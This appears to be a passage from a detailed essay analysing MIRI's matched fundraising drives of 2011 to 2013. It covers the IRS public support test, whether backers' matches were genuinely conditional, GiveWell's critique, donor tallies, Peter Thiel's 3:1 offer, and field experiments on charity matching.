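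The law allows large gifts, but a charity that relies on donations usually has to show that enough of its income comes from the public. Otherwise it becomes a private foundation, with stricter rules and less generous tax deductions for its donors. The Internal Revenue Service applies this public support test over five years, the current one and the four before it. The passage gave the period as four years, which was the rule until 2008.

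A charity passes automatically if at least one third of its support over the period is public. A charity with a lower share, but at least 10%, can still qualify if its circumstances show that it is organized to attract public support and keeps trying to do so. A private donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support for the period. Any excess still counts toward the total, so it lowers the public share. Grants from governments and from most other publicly supported charities are exempt from the 2% limit.

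As an example, take a charity that receives $3 million in five years, or $600,000 a year, which is within the range MIRI's staff gave GiveWell for one year's income. Each donor's limit is $60,000. Five large donors, all above the limit, have given $2.3 million between them, and small donors have given $700,000. All the small gifts count, along with $60,000 from each large donor, so public support is $1 million, exactly one third. Then one of the large donors offers another $100,000:

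| | Small gifts | Large gifts | Total | Public support | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $700,000 | $2,300,000 | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 33.3% |
| With the extra $100,000 | $700,000 | $2,400,000 | $3,100,000 | $1,010,000 | 32.6% |
| With $30,435 more in small gifts | $730,435 | $2,400,000 | $3,130,435 | $1,043,478 | 33.3% |

Accepting the $100,000 puts the charity below one third, and it takes about $30,400 in small gifts to bring it back. Each small dollar therefore lets the charity accept about $3.29 from the large donors and stay at one third. A reader's gift has this benefit even if the match is illusory, because the tax calculation depends on who gave the money, not why. The argument persuaded at least one reader. In the comments on *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*, someone who could have lived for most of a month on $100 made a "tiny donation", apparently of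 $5, partly because of "tax laws an' all that".

The benefit disappears if the charity is well above the threshold, or if no large donor wants to give more. The test is also a weak answer to bentarm. It would make a backer's condition believable if the charity could not safely take the money without small gifts to balance it. But a backer who gave $6,600, the average in this drive, would be far below a limit like the $60,000 in the example, so the whole gift would count as public support and MIRI would have had no tax reason to refuse it. The likely exceptions are people with a history of large gifts, such as Zahra, whose $123,000 from 2007 fell within the five years ending in 2011.

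### How much of a pledge depends on the match

Another member, shokwave, offered a model in which a backer has sincere reasons to give more when others match the gift, but would give something even if they didn't. In the model, the backer values private spending at the amount spent. The value of charity is the cube root of the dollars moved to it, so each further dollar does less good than the one before.

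Without a match, a gift of *x* dollars moves *x* dollars. The model compares the total value of giving with the total value of keeping the money, and finds the point where they are equal:

*x*^(1/3) = *x*, so *x* = 1

If someone else matches the gift, the same *x* dollars from the backer move 2*x*:

(2*x*)^(1/3) = *x*, so 2*x* = *x*³ and *x* = √2 ≈ 1.41

The backer gives $1 alone and $1.41 with a match. Comparing totals is a mistake, however, because it finds the gift at which the backer has gained nothing overall. A backer who wants the best outcome should stop earlier, when the last dollar given is worth just as much as a dollar kept. That requires the derivative of the value of giving to equal 1. Without a match:

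(1/3)*x*^(−2/3) = 1, so *x* = 3^(−3/2) ≈ 0.19

With one:

(2^(1/3)/3)*x*^(−2/3) = 1, so *x* = √2 × 3^(−3/2) ≈ 0.27

The amounts are much smaller, but the matched gift is again √2 times the unmatched one, so the error doesn't affect the proportion. Of every $1.41 the backer pledges, $1 would have reached MIRI anyway and 41 cents, or about 29%, depends on the match.

If all the summer's backers had been like this, they would have given about $88,000 of the $125,000 regardless of what readers donated, and about $37,000 would have been conditional. Readers' donations would have drawn extra money only after passing $88,000. The match would have been partly genuine, but the promise that every gift is doubled would still have been false.

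The 29% figure depends on the choice of a cube root. With a square root, the matched gift is twice the unmatched one, so half of it is conditional. With a logarithm, the backer gives the same amount in both cases, so none of it is conditional. At the other extreme, if each dollar MIRI receives is worth a constant amount between 50 cents and $1 to the backer, the backer gives nothing alone and everything with a match, as in the winter thread's defense of matching as a bargain. No one else knew which curve described the actual backers, and the backers may not have known either.

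A backer can avoid the problem by deciding how much to give if there were no match, giving that outright, and pledging only the additional amount. The whole pledge is then conditional, provided the backer keeps any unclaimed money. The $1,100 that might have gone on a party came close to this, since the backer had not otherwise expected to spend it.

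## The two drives of 2012 and MIRI's reliance on rationalists

In 2012 MIRI ran two more matched drives, one in the summer and one over the winter, and donors reached the matching limit both times. Before they gave, a charity evaluator had told them on MIRI's own forum that withholding their money would probably help MIRI's mission more than donating it.

### Karnofsky's advice to donors

When Holden Karnofsky interviewed MIRI's staff for GiveWell in February 2011, he wondered whether to tell MIRI's existing donors that it was a "hold", meaning they should keep giving, or a "sell", meaning they should stop. By May 11, 2012, he was close to "sell", and in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) he announced that GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI. Given MIRI's finances at the time, he thought withholding money was likely to serve the mission better than donating,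 though he did not argue that MIRI should have no funding at all.

Much of the post disputes MIRI's ideas about AI, but Karnofsky also doubted the organization itself. He saw no qualifications or achievements that suited its staff to their chosen task. He warned that people who try to imagine what a charity might achieve tend to think of charities they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones.

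Some supporters argued that if the future of humanity is at stake, even a minute chance that MIRI will help justifies a gift. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning Pascal's mugging, because anyone who accepts it can be persuaded to give money to a stranger who promises something enormous enough. Karnofsky rejected the argument, and so did MIRI's staff, who had told him in 2011 that they did not use it, though others might on their behalf. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met had relied mainly on it. Donors who reasoned that way had little reason to react to his criticisms, since even a badly run charity has a minute chance of success.

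Karnofsky posted the critique only on LessWrong, not on GiveWell's blog, because he believed everyone interested would see it on LessWrong. His belief is useful evidence of how closely MIRI's audience overlapped with LessWrong's readers, since he was an outsider with no stake in the forum.

Muehlhauser had read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones that MIRI had never answered clearly in writing. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) argued that many people already considered the risk of human extinction supremely important and only had to choose among the few groups working on it, where MIRI had something of its own to contribute. A commenter asked Karnofsky how likely a better organization was to appear within five or ten years if MIRI's donors set their money aside. The question was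 fair, because withholding money helps only if a better organization appears or if MIRI improves to win the money back.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, and Muehlhauser, its executive director, disagreed publicly about whether MIRI needed more money to improve. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI could not have made its recent improvements on its earlier budgets. Muehlhauser replied that several of them had cost very little, and others had cost less than things MIRI had already paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for Visiting Fellows. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had lacked the ability to run the organization, the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and donors had kept it going long enough to hire Muehlhauser. This is a reason for donors to be patient with a struggling charity, but those donors had also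 funded the years of poor management and might have ended them sooner by threatening to stop giving.

One reader said that a friend studying accounting had heard about the 2009 theft and would never donate to a charity without audited accounts. Muehlhauser answered that MIRI was hiring a bookkeeper to get its records ready for an audit, and that this also required donations. He offered to let people earmark their gifts for that purpose.

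### The summer drive

The first drive after the critique had a higher cap than the drives of 2010–11 and summer 2011. MIRI (2012) promised to match gifts dollar for dollar up to $150,000 until July 31. It named only four backers, Tallinn, Tomer Kagan, Alexei Andreev and Brandon Reinhart, so they were putting up an average of $37,500 each, compared with about $6,600 for the nineteen backers of the previous summer. In 2011, Bentarm had doubted that regular supporters would really keep their money if nobody matched it, and that doubt seems especially apt for Kagan, who sat on MIRI's board.

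In *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st*, Muehlhauser (2012) told LessWrong that the drive's total was $70,000, or 47% of the cap. He said one donor had failed to pay a $46,000 pledge despite repeated reminders. Supporters were anxious for MIRI to move from building a movement to doing research, and he agreed. He knew of one or two people who could write up Yudkowsky's technical ideas and wanted the job, but he did not have the cash to hire them. Repairing the organization also took time and money, and was "generally unexciting to donors".

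The unpaid pledge equaled nearly a third of the summer cap. Muehlhauser did not say whether it was part of a drive. If it was, it shows a risk of counting pledges as money, as MIRI had done with monthly pledges in 2011. A drive can reach its target and still leave the charity short if some donors don't pay.

According to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), donors reached the cap near 6 p.m. on July 29, and the drive raised $300,000 with the match. They finished two days early, as in the previous summer. One donor gave twice as much as in earlier drives, partly because MIRI had responded well to Karnofsky's critique, so the critique may have brought in some money. It may also have lost MIRI some donations, but anyone who had stopped giving because of it had no reason to say so in a fundraising thread.

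The newsletter also profiled Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since August 2004, almost five years before LessWrong existed. Powell had sometimes found this hard, especially during two months of unpaid leave to help an aging father. The payments totaled more than $20,000 and made Powell MIRI's eighth-largest publicly listed donor. The list may have left out people who wanted privacy, but if $20,000 over eight years was enough for eighth place, very few people can have given MIRI large sums.

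### Who gave in the winter

MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), announced on December 6, had a cap of $115,000 and eight backers. Evans, Zahra and Andreev had backed earlier drives, and Mihály Bárász had taken part in a MIRI research workshop that year. The others were Jeff Bone, Michael Blume, Guy Srinivasan and Kevin Fischer. MIRI told readers that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough supporters and potential researchers for it to "pivot to research", and that it now needed money to hire the researchers.

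Readers announced their gifts on LessWrong as usual. In the comments on *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute*, seventeen of them, as far as one can tell, stated the amount of a single gift to MIRI. Converted at the exchange rates of the time, the gifts add up like this:

| Size of gift | Donors | Total | Share of announced money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2 | $40,000 | 81% |
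| $1,000 to $3,000 | 3 | about $6,200 | 13% |
| $100 to $999 | 9 | about $2,900 | 6% |
| Under $100 | 3 | $90 | 0.2% |
| All | 17 | about $49,200 | 100% |

The tally leaves out gifts to CFAR and $250 that a donor's bank refused to send. It comes to 43% of the $115,000 cap, compared with about a quarter in the Tallinn-Evans thread. But two people account for the entire increase. The other readers announced about $9,200, or 8% of the cap. The median gift of all seventeen was about $300.

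One of the two had also given $110,000 earlier in the year, bringing the donor's 2012 total to $130,000, more than the winter cap. The donor was a programmer who had planned to live cheaply and freelance occasionally, until companies began asking to buy software the donor had been giving away. If much of the $110,000 arrived in July, it would also account for a large part of the summer drive, but the donor did not give a date.

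Each of these two also gave more than the winter backers' average of about $14,400. For gifts this large, the main difference between a backer and an ordinary donor was whether they had talked to MIRI before the drive or donated during it.

Four more readers were giving monthly, two of them $1,000, one $500 and one $100, for a total of $2,600. Only one of these pledges, for $1,000, was new. In the 45 days of the drive, each donor would have made one or two payments, together worth $2,600 to $5,200. If MIRI again counted monthly pledges at their value for the next 12 months, the new one would have added $12,000 to the total. Counting all four that way would add $31,200 and bring the readers' share to 70% of the cap. But most of that money would have arrived after the drive, and three of the four donors would probably have given it anyway.

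### A cap that always fills

MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) confirms that donors met the $115,000 goal, for a total of $230,000 with the match. It says the drive lasted 45 days, from December 6 to January 20, but does not mention that the deadline was originally January 5.

While the drive was open, a reader had asked whether to wait in case MIRI offered a more generous match later. A commenter saw no point in waiting even for an ordinary match, because MIRI had "completed all matching drives to 100%". If other people will claim all the matching money anyway, a donor gains nothing by giving during a drive.

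The claim about the record was nearly right. Donors had reached the matching cap in early 2010, in the Tallinn-Evans drive, and in the summers of 2011 and 2012. MIRI's *2011 Machine Intelligence Research Institute Winter Fundraiser* (2011) sought $100,000, apparently without a match, so it neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The likely exception is Thiel's 2007 challenge, which two readers remembered as falling short.

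A donor can work out roughly what such a record does to the promise of doubling. Let *p* be the chance that other people will fill the cap without her. If they don't, each dollar she gives brings MIRI two. If they do, it brings one dollar when the others keep giving after the cap is full, and nothing when they stop. With *k* standing for that 1 or 0, MIRI's expected gain from her dollar is

2(1 − *p*) + *kp*

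Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of *p* from the record. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the estimated chance of another is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). All four caps were filled, so *p* is 5/6, and her dollar is worth about $1.17 to MIRI if the others keep giving and 33 cents if they stop. If she includes Thiel's two earlier challenges, one filled and one apparently not, *p* falls to 3/4 and the figures rise to $1.25 and 50 cents. All four figures are well below the advertised $2, and they assume the backers are sincere.

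Past drives may be a poor guide, however, since the caps filled partly because donors believed their gifts would be doubled. If all of them held back because earlier drives had filled, the next one would fail. The outcome of the winter drive also depended heavily on two people, whose checks covered 35% of the cap. With about eleven days left, a reader found it "rather worrisome" that the progress bar was less than a third full. The reply was that the bar lagged behind donations and that most of the money normally came in at the last minute. A small donor could not tell from the bar whether another $20,000 was on its way.

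Another suggestion in the thread was that the best role was to be a backer. That makes sense if caps always fill, because an ordinary donor's dollar then brings in no extra matching money, while a backer who raises the cap by a dollar may draw another dollar from people who would have stopped at the lower figure. This works only while donors are still willing to fill the higher cap.

A commenter recalled a year later that the winter drive had reached its goal only after its deadline was extended. If so, the drive would have failed on its original terms, and the backers could have kept part of their $115,000. They evidently agreed to wait, so the unclaimed matching money that a donor hurried to secure on January 4 would still be on offer on January 6.

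The extension does not show that the match was illusory, since the backers may have been flexible about the date while still requiring other people to give the full $115,000. But if MIRI and its backers are willing to extend a drive until the cap fills, one more gift only makes it fill sooner, and the backers pay the same total as they would if the cap had been certain to fill by the first deadline.

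### CFAR and the same readers

CFAR, the rationality training group that MIRI had just spun off, was also appealing to MIRI's supporters for money that winter, as the Singularity Institute had told them to expect in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). During the summer, donors who preferred rationality training could earmark gifts to MIRI for CFAR. By winter CFAR had its own match, with a cap of $60,000 and a deadline of January 31, 2013.

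Yudkowsky promoted CFAR's drive to readers of his Harry Potter story, HPMOR. In an author's note on the story's website that December, he offered to work on it full-time until it was finished if they gave CFAR a total of $1 million. MIRI, which paid his salary, had approved the offer, so it was apparently willing to give up much of its best-known researcher's time to raise money for another charity.

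This puzzled a LessWrong reader who had been saving money for MIRI. The reader found Yudkowsky's request for CFAR "very convincing" and had heard that MIRI was steering people to CFAR, but could not see why MIRI would do so just as it turned from building a community to technical research. The reader asked whether MIRI or CFAR should get the money.

In the winter thread, Yudkowsky answered that he hoped CFAR would eventually grow larger than MIRI on money from its own supporters, leaving people whose main concern was human extinction to fund MIRI. But CFAR was still young and short of money, and MIRI needed it to succeed. He guessed that a dollar did somewhat more good at CFAR than at MIRI.

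However, he thought the choice mattered less than it seemed, because MIRI had already given CFAR money and would probably lend it more. Suppose MIRI plans to pass on $50,000 to CFAR, and a donor gives CFAR $2,000 directly. If MIRI then reduces its own contribution by the full $2,000, CFAR still ends up with $50,000 and MIRI has $2,000 more, just as if the donor had given to MIRI.

Yudkowsky added that MIRI moved money in round numbers, so a $2,000 gift would stay where the donor put it. The two budgets were therefore interchangeable for large sums, or for many small gifts taken together, but a reader making one small gift could still choose between them. He had also said that MIRI was deliberately giving CFAR amounts at the low end of what seemed reasonable, in the hope that CFAR would prove good at raising its own money. He thought the low funding made the next dollar worth more at CFAR,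 but given this hope, he considered the choice close enough to settle by flipping a coin.

He made one exception for matching. If donors filled one charity's cap, the next gift should probably go to the other until its cap was full too. Given MIRI's record, this exception favored CFAR more than he acknowledged. Donors had filled all of MIRI's recent caps, whereas CFAR was holding its first drive, so a gift to CFAR was more likely to release matching money that would otherwise go unclaimed.

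Muehlhauser advised giving to whichever organization the donor was more excited to support. When somebody asked whether he really believed excitement should decide, he answered that both organizations did great good and nobody could tell which did more with the next dollar. He reasoned that most people give based on emotion and will give more to the cause that excites them. The reader who had asked the original question thought the choice was a toss-up, found MIRI more motivating and gave it $250.

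Few people in the thread chose CFAR. One gave it $1,000, another gave it $500 during the drive, and a third planned to give it $650, the same amount as their gift to MIRI. These amounts total $2,150, compared with the $49,200 announced for MIRI, but people who favored CFAR had less reason to comment on MIRI's appeal.

### Funding without rationalists

Yudkowsky had claimed that MIRI could not survive in the long term unless CFAR succeeded. A reader called this "extremely strong" and asked whether he had no other plan. Yudkowsky replied that he had backup plans, but that they tended to look like founding CFAR again. He knew of no good way to increase MIRI's funding, or to find researchers for its core work, without rationalists, by which he meant people drawn to the kind of reasoning that LessWrong taught. He had spent years trying other things before LessWrong "started actually working".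 He wrote that people who thought it should be possible to fund MIRI without "all that rationality stuff" had not tried it.

Another commenter asked how much of this was about researchers and how much about money. Yudkowsky said he had put less effort into finding researchers, and suspected that with enough money he could identify suitable people and talk to them. By his account, then, MIRI relied on rationalists mainly as donors. When someone asked how much it would take to stop fundraising and assemble a full team, another reader recalled that Yudkowsky had once put the figure at $10 million a year; the two drives of 2012 had raised $530,000.

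Yudkowsky was in a good position to judge because he had lived through the earlier attempts, including the mailing-list appeal he described in *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*. But he was also trying to persuade rationalists to fund a charity for training more rationalists. His evidence shows that MIRI had failed to raise much money elsewhere. That could reflect the weak management that he and Muehlhauser had both admitted to that year, and a better-run charity might have raised more from the same outsiders.

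Muehlhauser supported him from the staff's experience, saying that people who came to MIRI through an interest in rationality had, on average, been more useful than those who came through transhumanism or the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will transform the world. He found that people with good reasoning skills usually accepted the basic case about AI risk quickly, while the others reached conclusions that often seemed "damn-near random" even after discussion. He gave no numbers, and he seems, from his explanation, to have counted agreeing with MIRI as part of being useful.

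MIRI also knew many of its supporters personally. When a reader worried that Canadians were giving to a separate Canadian association, where donations did not qualify for the match, Muehlhauser replied that little money was at stake. MIRI knew who all its biggest Canadian supporters were and had explained the situation to each of them.

He listed five exceptions to his rule about rationalists: Edwin Evans, Rick Schwall, Peter Thiel, Carl Shulman and Louie Helm. These were large exceptions for fundraising, because Thiel had supplied between a third and a half of MIRI's income in the year before the GiveWell interview, and Evans had helped to back three of the four matched drives since the end of 2010. Powell was another steady donor whose support predated the forum. LessWrong readers had made many of the matched gifts, and some had helped to back the drives, but some of MIRI's largest sums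 still came from people it had met another way.

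## Peter Thiel's three-to-one match in winter 2013

In the comments on *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute*, someone evidently speaking for MIRI told a reader wondering about a more generous match that the organization had never offered one and had "no current plans for one". A year later, Thiel agreed to match some donors' gifts three to one.

Before that, MIRI ran another ordinary drive, the *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013), in which Tallinn, Alexei Andreev, Rick Schwall and Loren Merritt offered to match every donation dollar for dollar until August 15, up to $200,000. Donors only just reached the cap. At 8:45 on the last evening, MIRI announced on Facebook that it still needed $555, and eight minutes later Benjamin Hoffman, presumably the Ben Hoffman who later argued against charity matching, gave exactly that amount. MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!*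 (2013) reports a total of $400,000 "all told", which includes the match. It was MIRI's largest fundraiser up to then.

The winter 2012 drive needed an extra fifteen days to reach $115,000, and this one met its goal only a few hours before the deadline. MIRI's supporters may have been near the limit of what they would give for a 1:1 match. They may also have been waiting until the end, as donors had in earlier drives.

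### The terms

Thiel was the only backer of the match that winter. MIRI announced that he would match every donation dollar for dollar until January 15, 2014, and would pay three dollars for each dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone who had previously given MIRI less than $5,000 and now gave or pledged at least $5,000. Thiel would pay no more than $250,000 in total, and MIRI did not expect to reach that limit unless many people took up the 3:1 offer.

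Existing MIRI donors could still count as new large donors, including someone who had given $100 a year for a decade. But one LessWrong reader who mailed a $10,000 check expected only the 1:1 match, having already given too much to qualify for more.

MIRI also made the $5,000 threshold easier to reach. It counted six months of pledged monthly donations as one gift, and it counted money that a donor's employer added. It accepted Bitcoin and Ripple at their market value on the day, and pointed out that both had recently jumped in price. For a donor who had never given before, the sums work out like this:

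| Donor pays | Employer adds | Thiel adds | MIRI receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,999 at once | $0 | $4,999 | $9,998 |
| $5,000 at once | $0 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| $834 a month for six months | $0 | $15,012 | $20,016 |
| $2,500 at once | $2,500 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

In the first two rows, one more dollar took the donor over the threshold and brought MIRI another $10,002. A donor who had planned to give $2,000 could raise the total from $4,000 to $20,000 by giving $3,000 more, an increase of over five dollars for each extra dollar given.

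In the comments on *MIRI’s Winter 2013 Matching Challenge*, a reader noted that the $2,500 gift in the last row grew eightfold, and more than tenfold after US tax deductions. The second figure is right for anyone who saves more than 20% of a gift in tax. At a 25% rate, the donor pays $1,875 after tax and MIRI receives 10.7 times that. The reader who mailed $10,000 had a less generous employer, which would match only $1,000 a year.

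MIRI urged people to donate because it did not know whether it could offer the 3:1 rate again. This appeal was fairer than the "Donate now" that had annoyed a reader in 2011. MIRI's *2014 Winter Matching Challenge* (2014) matched donations only 1:1, up to $100,000, and 83 donors reached that limit.

### How much donors gave

The fundraiser moved much faster than the summer one. By December 24, more than three weeks before the deadline, the progress bar stood at almost $232,000. Patrick LaVictoire made the gift that filled it. In *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013), posted on December 26, MIRI said it had not expected to finish so quickly. It credited the 3:1 offer, which had brought in ten new large donors, "an uncommonly high number".

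The $232,000 shown on the bar seems to be the amount Thiel owed, rather than the amount donors had given. The bar ended at $250,000, which was the limit on Thiel's payments, and MIRI called this the "matching total" when the bar was full. In a 1:1 match the two amounts are equal, but at 3:1 a $5,000 gift would move the bar by $15,000.

MIRI did not publish the overall total when the drive closed, but the terms put limits on it. Let *x* be the money from new large donors, including their employers' contributions, and *y* the money from everybody else. Since Thiel paid up to his limit,

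3*x* + *y* = 250,000

Ten new large donors gave at least $5,000 each, so *x* is at least $50,000 and *y* is at most $100,000. Together they gave *x* + *y* = 250,000 − 2*x*, which is at most $150,000. The $10,000 check at 1:1 gives a lower limit, because it makes *y* at least $10,000 and *x* at most $80,000, for a minimum of $90,000. The drive can be compared with its neighbors as follows:

| Drive | Match ratio | Others gave | Backers paid | Total |
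|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2012 | 1:1 | $115,000 | $115,000 | $230,000 |
| Summer 2013 | 1:1 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Winter 2013 | 1:1 and 3:1 | $90,000–150,000 | $250,000 | $340,000–400,000 |
| Winter 2014 | 1:1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

If this reading of the bar is right, donors gave at least $50,000 less of their own money than in the summer, and MIRI raised no more in total, although the backer put up $50,000 more. The drive filled quickly partly because the three-to-one match required less from donors. But MIRI stopped asking for money with almost three weeks left, before the usual last-minute gifts, so donors may have been willing to give more than the table shows.

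Thiel gave $250,000, the limit of the match, in the year from March 2013, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014). He had given the same amount in the year before the GiveWell interview, and he promised it again for 2014, with only $100,000 of it depending on other donors. The matching money may therefore have been his usual gift.

### Benja's prediction

The question about a better match had drawn a second answer in the 2012 thread. A member called Benja could not see what MIRI would gain from a higher ratio. If the backers are willing to give a fixed amount *N*, and others give enough to claim all of it at a ratio of *r* dollars to one, the others have given *N*/*r* and the charity receives

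*N* + *N*/*r*

Benja worked this out for 1:1 and 2:1. The same formula covers Thiel's 3:1, shown here with his $250,000:

| Match ratio | Others must give | Total raised | Total if *N* is $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | *N* | 2*N* | $500,000 |
| 2:1 | *N*/2 | 1.5*N* | $375,000 |
| 3:1 | *N*/3 | 1.33*N* | $333,333 |

A higher ratio uses up the backers' money with fewer gifts. Benja allowed for two exceptions. The backers might offer more money if the ratio were higher, though he saw no reason why they would. Or donors might give so little at 1:1 that much of the match would go unclaimed, but enough at 2:1 to claim all of it. He called this "a very unlikely story".

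For the second exception, Benja calculated that the other donors would have to give less than *N*/2 at 1:1. That is correct only if the backers pay all of *N* whatever happens, so that the charity receives *N* plus the gifts. If the backers keep the unclaimed part, a 1:1 drive raises twice the gifts, and 2:1 raises more whenever those gifts would be below three quarters of *N*. For 3:1 the threshold is two thirds of *N*. The exception was therefore less far-fetched than Benja thought, provided the match was genuine and the backers would have kept the unclaimed money.

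He returned to the thread in December 2013, when the bar stood at almost $232,000, and wrote that he needed to "eat my hat" about the unlikely story. He contrasted this drive with the two slower ones before it. He acknowledged that MIRI was growing anyway, but thought many people had clearly wanted the 3:1 rate.

He stood by the rest of his comment, including his advice on whether to wait for a better match. He had argued that a donor willing to give at 1:1 should do so now, because this leaves more of the later matching money for people who will give only at the higher rate. The advice makes sense if the later match has a fixed limit that other donors will reach. Following it takes some restraint, though, because the same $5,000 would look twice as effective if the donor waited.

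Benja may have conceded too much. He described the $232,000 as donated, but it was probably the amount Thiel owed. Whether his prediction failed depends on how much a 1:1 match of $250,000 would have raised that winter. For such a match to bring in more than the $340,000 to $400,000 that MIRI received, other donors would have had to give more than $170,000 to $200,000. They had given $200,000 in the summer and $115,000 the winter before, so they might or might not have given enough. MIRI expected to miss the cap without the 3:1 offer, which supports Benja's concession.

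The growth Benja mentioned is also hard to judge. MIRI reported that its funding rose by about 75% from 2012 to 2013, but $525,000 of that came from one person, Jed McCaleb, in Ripple's currency, XRP. Without his gift, the increase would have been 20% at most.

### Experiments on matching

Another reader in the 2012 thread vaguely remembered a study in which raising the match ratio made little difference. The description fits the experiment in Karlan and List's *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). The experiment remains one of the best tests of the question because it was large and its participants were deciding what to do with their own money.

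The two economists worked with a liberal American nonprofit that campaigned on civil liberties. In August 2005 it sent a four-page fundraising letter to 50,083 people who had given before. Karlan and List randomly chose a third of them to receive the letter with no mention of a match. The others read that a "concerned fellow member" would match their gift at 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1, again chosen at random. The researchers also varied the limit on the matching money, from $25,000 to $100,000 or unstated, and the size of the gift in an example. They counted donations made within a month:

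| Offer | Share who gave | Donors' own money per letter | Including the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2:1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3:1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Across the three offers combined, a match raised the share who gave by 22% and the money from donors by 19%. The money rose because more people gave; the average gift stayed at around $45. The differences among the ratios were small enough to be due to chance. Neither the example nor the limit on the match made a meaningful difference.

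These results support Benja's arithmetic for a charity with plenty of people to ask. At 1:1, the charity needs about 107,000 letters to use up $100,000 of matching money and ends up with $200,000. At 3:1, it needs about 36,000 letters and ends up with $133,000. But a charity that knows only 30,000 people raises about $56,000 at 1:1, leaving most of the match unclaimed, and about $113,000 at 3:1. Donors give the same $28,000 in both cases, so the entire gain comes from the backer. MIRI had a small circle of supporters, so its position was more like the second charity's.

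Other researchers have found weaker effects. Karlan and List describe an experiment in which Daniel Rondeau and List sent 3,000 letters to supporters of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. A 1:1 match did less well than announcing that a donor had already given, although the experiment could not measure either effect precisely. In another experiment, Stephan Meier offered Zurich students a match of 25 or 50 cents on the dollar. The 50-cent match made them more likely to give at first, but in the long run students who had received a match gave less than those who had not. If MIRI's donors behaved the same way, part of what a drive gained would be offset by smaller donations to later drives.

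The size of the effect also depends on the audience. In Karlan and List's experiment, a match raised 55% more per letter in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and made little difference elsewhere. Kuhn, who reviewed seven field experiments for his personal website, found many of them seriously flawed. He still expected a match to bring in more donors, because of urgency and the example of other donors, but did not expect the ratio to matter much.

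A recent meta-analysis by Clochard, Imai and colleagues is more favorable to matching. They estimate how donations respond to the price of giving, which is what a donor pays for the charity to receive a dollar. A 1:1 match lowers this price from a dollar to 50 cents, and a 3:1 match lowers it to 25 cents. They estimate a price elasticity of −2.44 under matching, meaning that a 1% lower price is associated with about 2.4% higher donations. When the charity gives donors a partial refund instead, the elasticity is only −0.73, even though the two offers can be made mathematically equivalent. The gap is smaller in field experiments than in the laboratory.

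Economists often measure such elasticities on everything the charity receives, including the match. On that measure, −1 means that donors give the same amount of their own money whatever the match ratio. This happened in the letters between 1:1 and 3:1, where halving the price doubled the money received. An elasticity of −2.44 would mean that donors also give much more of their own money when the price falls. Given such differences, it is not surprising that Hung, Lu and Hung (2026) call the evidence on price inconsistent in *Are Donors Sensitive to the Price of Giving?*

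### A higher rate for new large donors

None of this directly tests Thiel's offer. Karlan and List excluded anyone who had previously given more than $1,000, and the typical gift in their experiment was less than a hundredth of what Thiel required. Their donors got the same match rate on a $20 gift as on a $2,000 one. Thiel's offer gave people a reason to reach a particular amount, which could lead them to give more even if a higher match rate on gifts of any size would not.

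It also cost him less than a general 3:1 match. If every donor had qualified for 3:1, the reader who mailed $10,000 would have drawn $30,000 in matching funds, probably for a gift MIRI would have received anyway. Under the actual terms, that gift drew $10,000.

Carl Shulman made this case in the comments on GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*. Good Ventures, a foundation that GiveWell advised, was matching donations to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. Shulman argued that if a foundation uses a match to attract new donors, committed donors who take part waste its money. He suggested distinguishing between new and old donors, and gave Thiel's drive as an example.

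Shulman also warned that if people come to expect such offers, they may put off giving until they can make one large gift. For example, a supporter who gave $2,500 in winter 2012 and $2,500 in winter 2013 would have drawn $5,000 from the backers, while one who gave nothing the first winter and $5,000 the next would have drawn $15,000 from Thiel. MIRI would have been rewarding the supporter who had left it short of money for a year. Shulman thought that a limit on the match would reduce the problem, and recommended testing the idea.

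The extra money is best seen as the cost of recruiting a large donor. Thiel paid $10,000 more on a $5,000 gift than he would have at 1:1, so the ten recruits used at least $100,000 that could otherwise have matched ordinary gifts. A recruit who gave another $5,000 a year would cover the difference in two years. Whether the offer paid off therefore depends on how many of the ten kept giving and how many would have become large donors without it.

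Some donors would probably have given without the match. One reader, who had just carried out a "master plan" of getting a job in Silicon Valley to donate to MIRI, called the offer fortuitous and gave $10,000. At 3:1, that would have brought in $30,000 from Thiel.

MIRI also found few of its larger donors outside its usual circles. It asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four named his Harry Potter story. About half said they were excited by MIRI's new focus on technical research, which may also help explain why more people gave large sums that year.

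### Gifts moved in time or to CFAR

A member called Yvain announced that he had "borrowed from future-Yvain's expected contributions to MIRI" to give $5,000, enough to qualify for the higher rate. If he would otherwise have given $1,000 in each of the next five years, always during a 1:1 drive, MIRI would have received $10,000 in total. By giving the same $5,000 at once, he raised that total to $20,000. MIRI also had the money sooner, and its representative had said the previous winter that it valued money now much more than money later.

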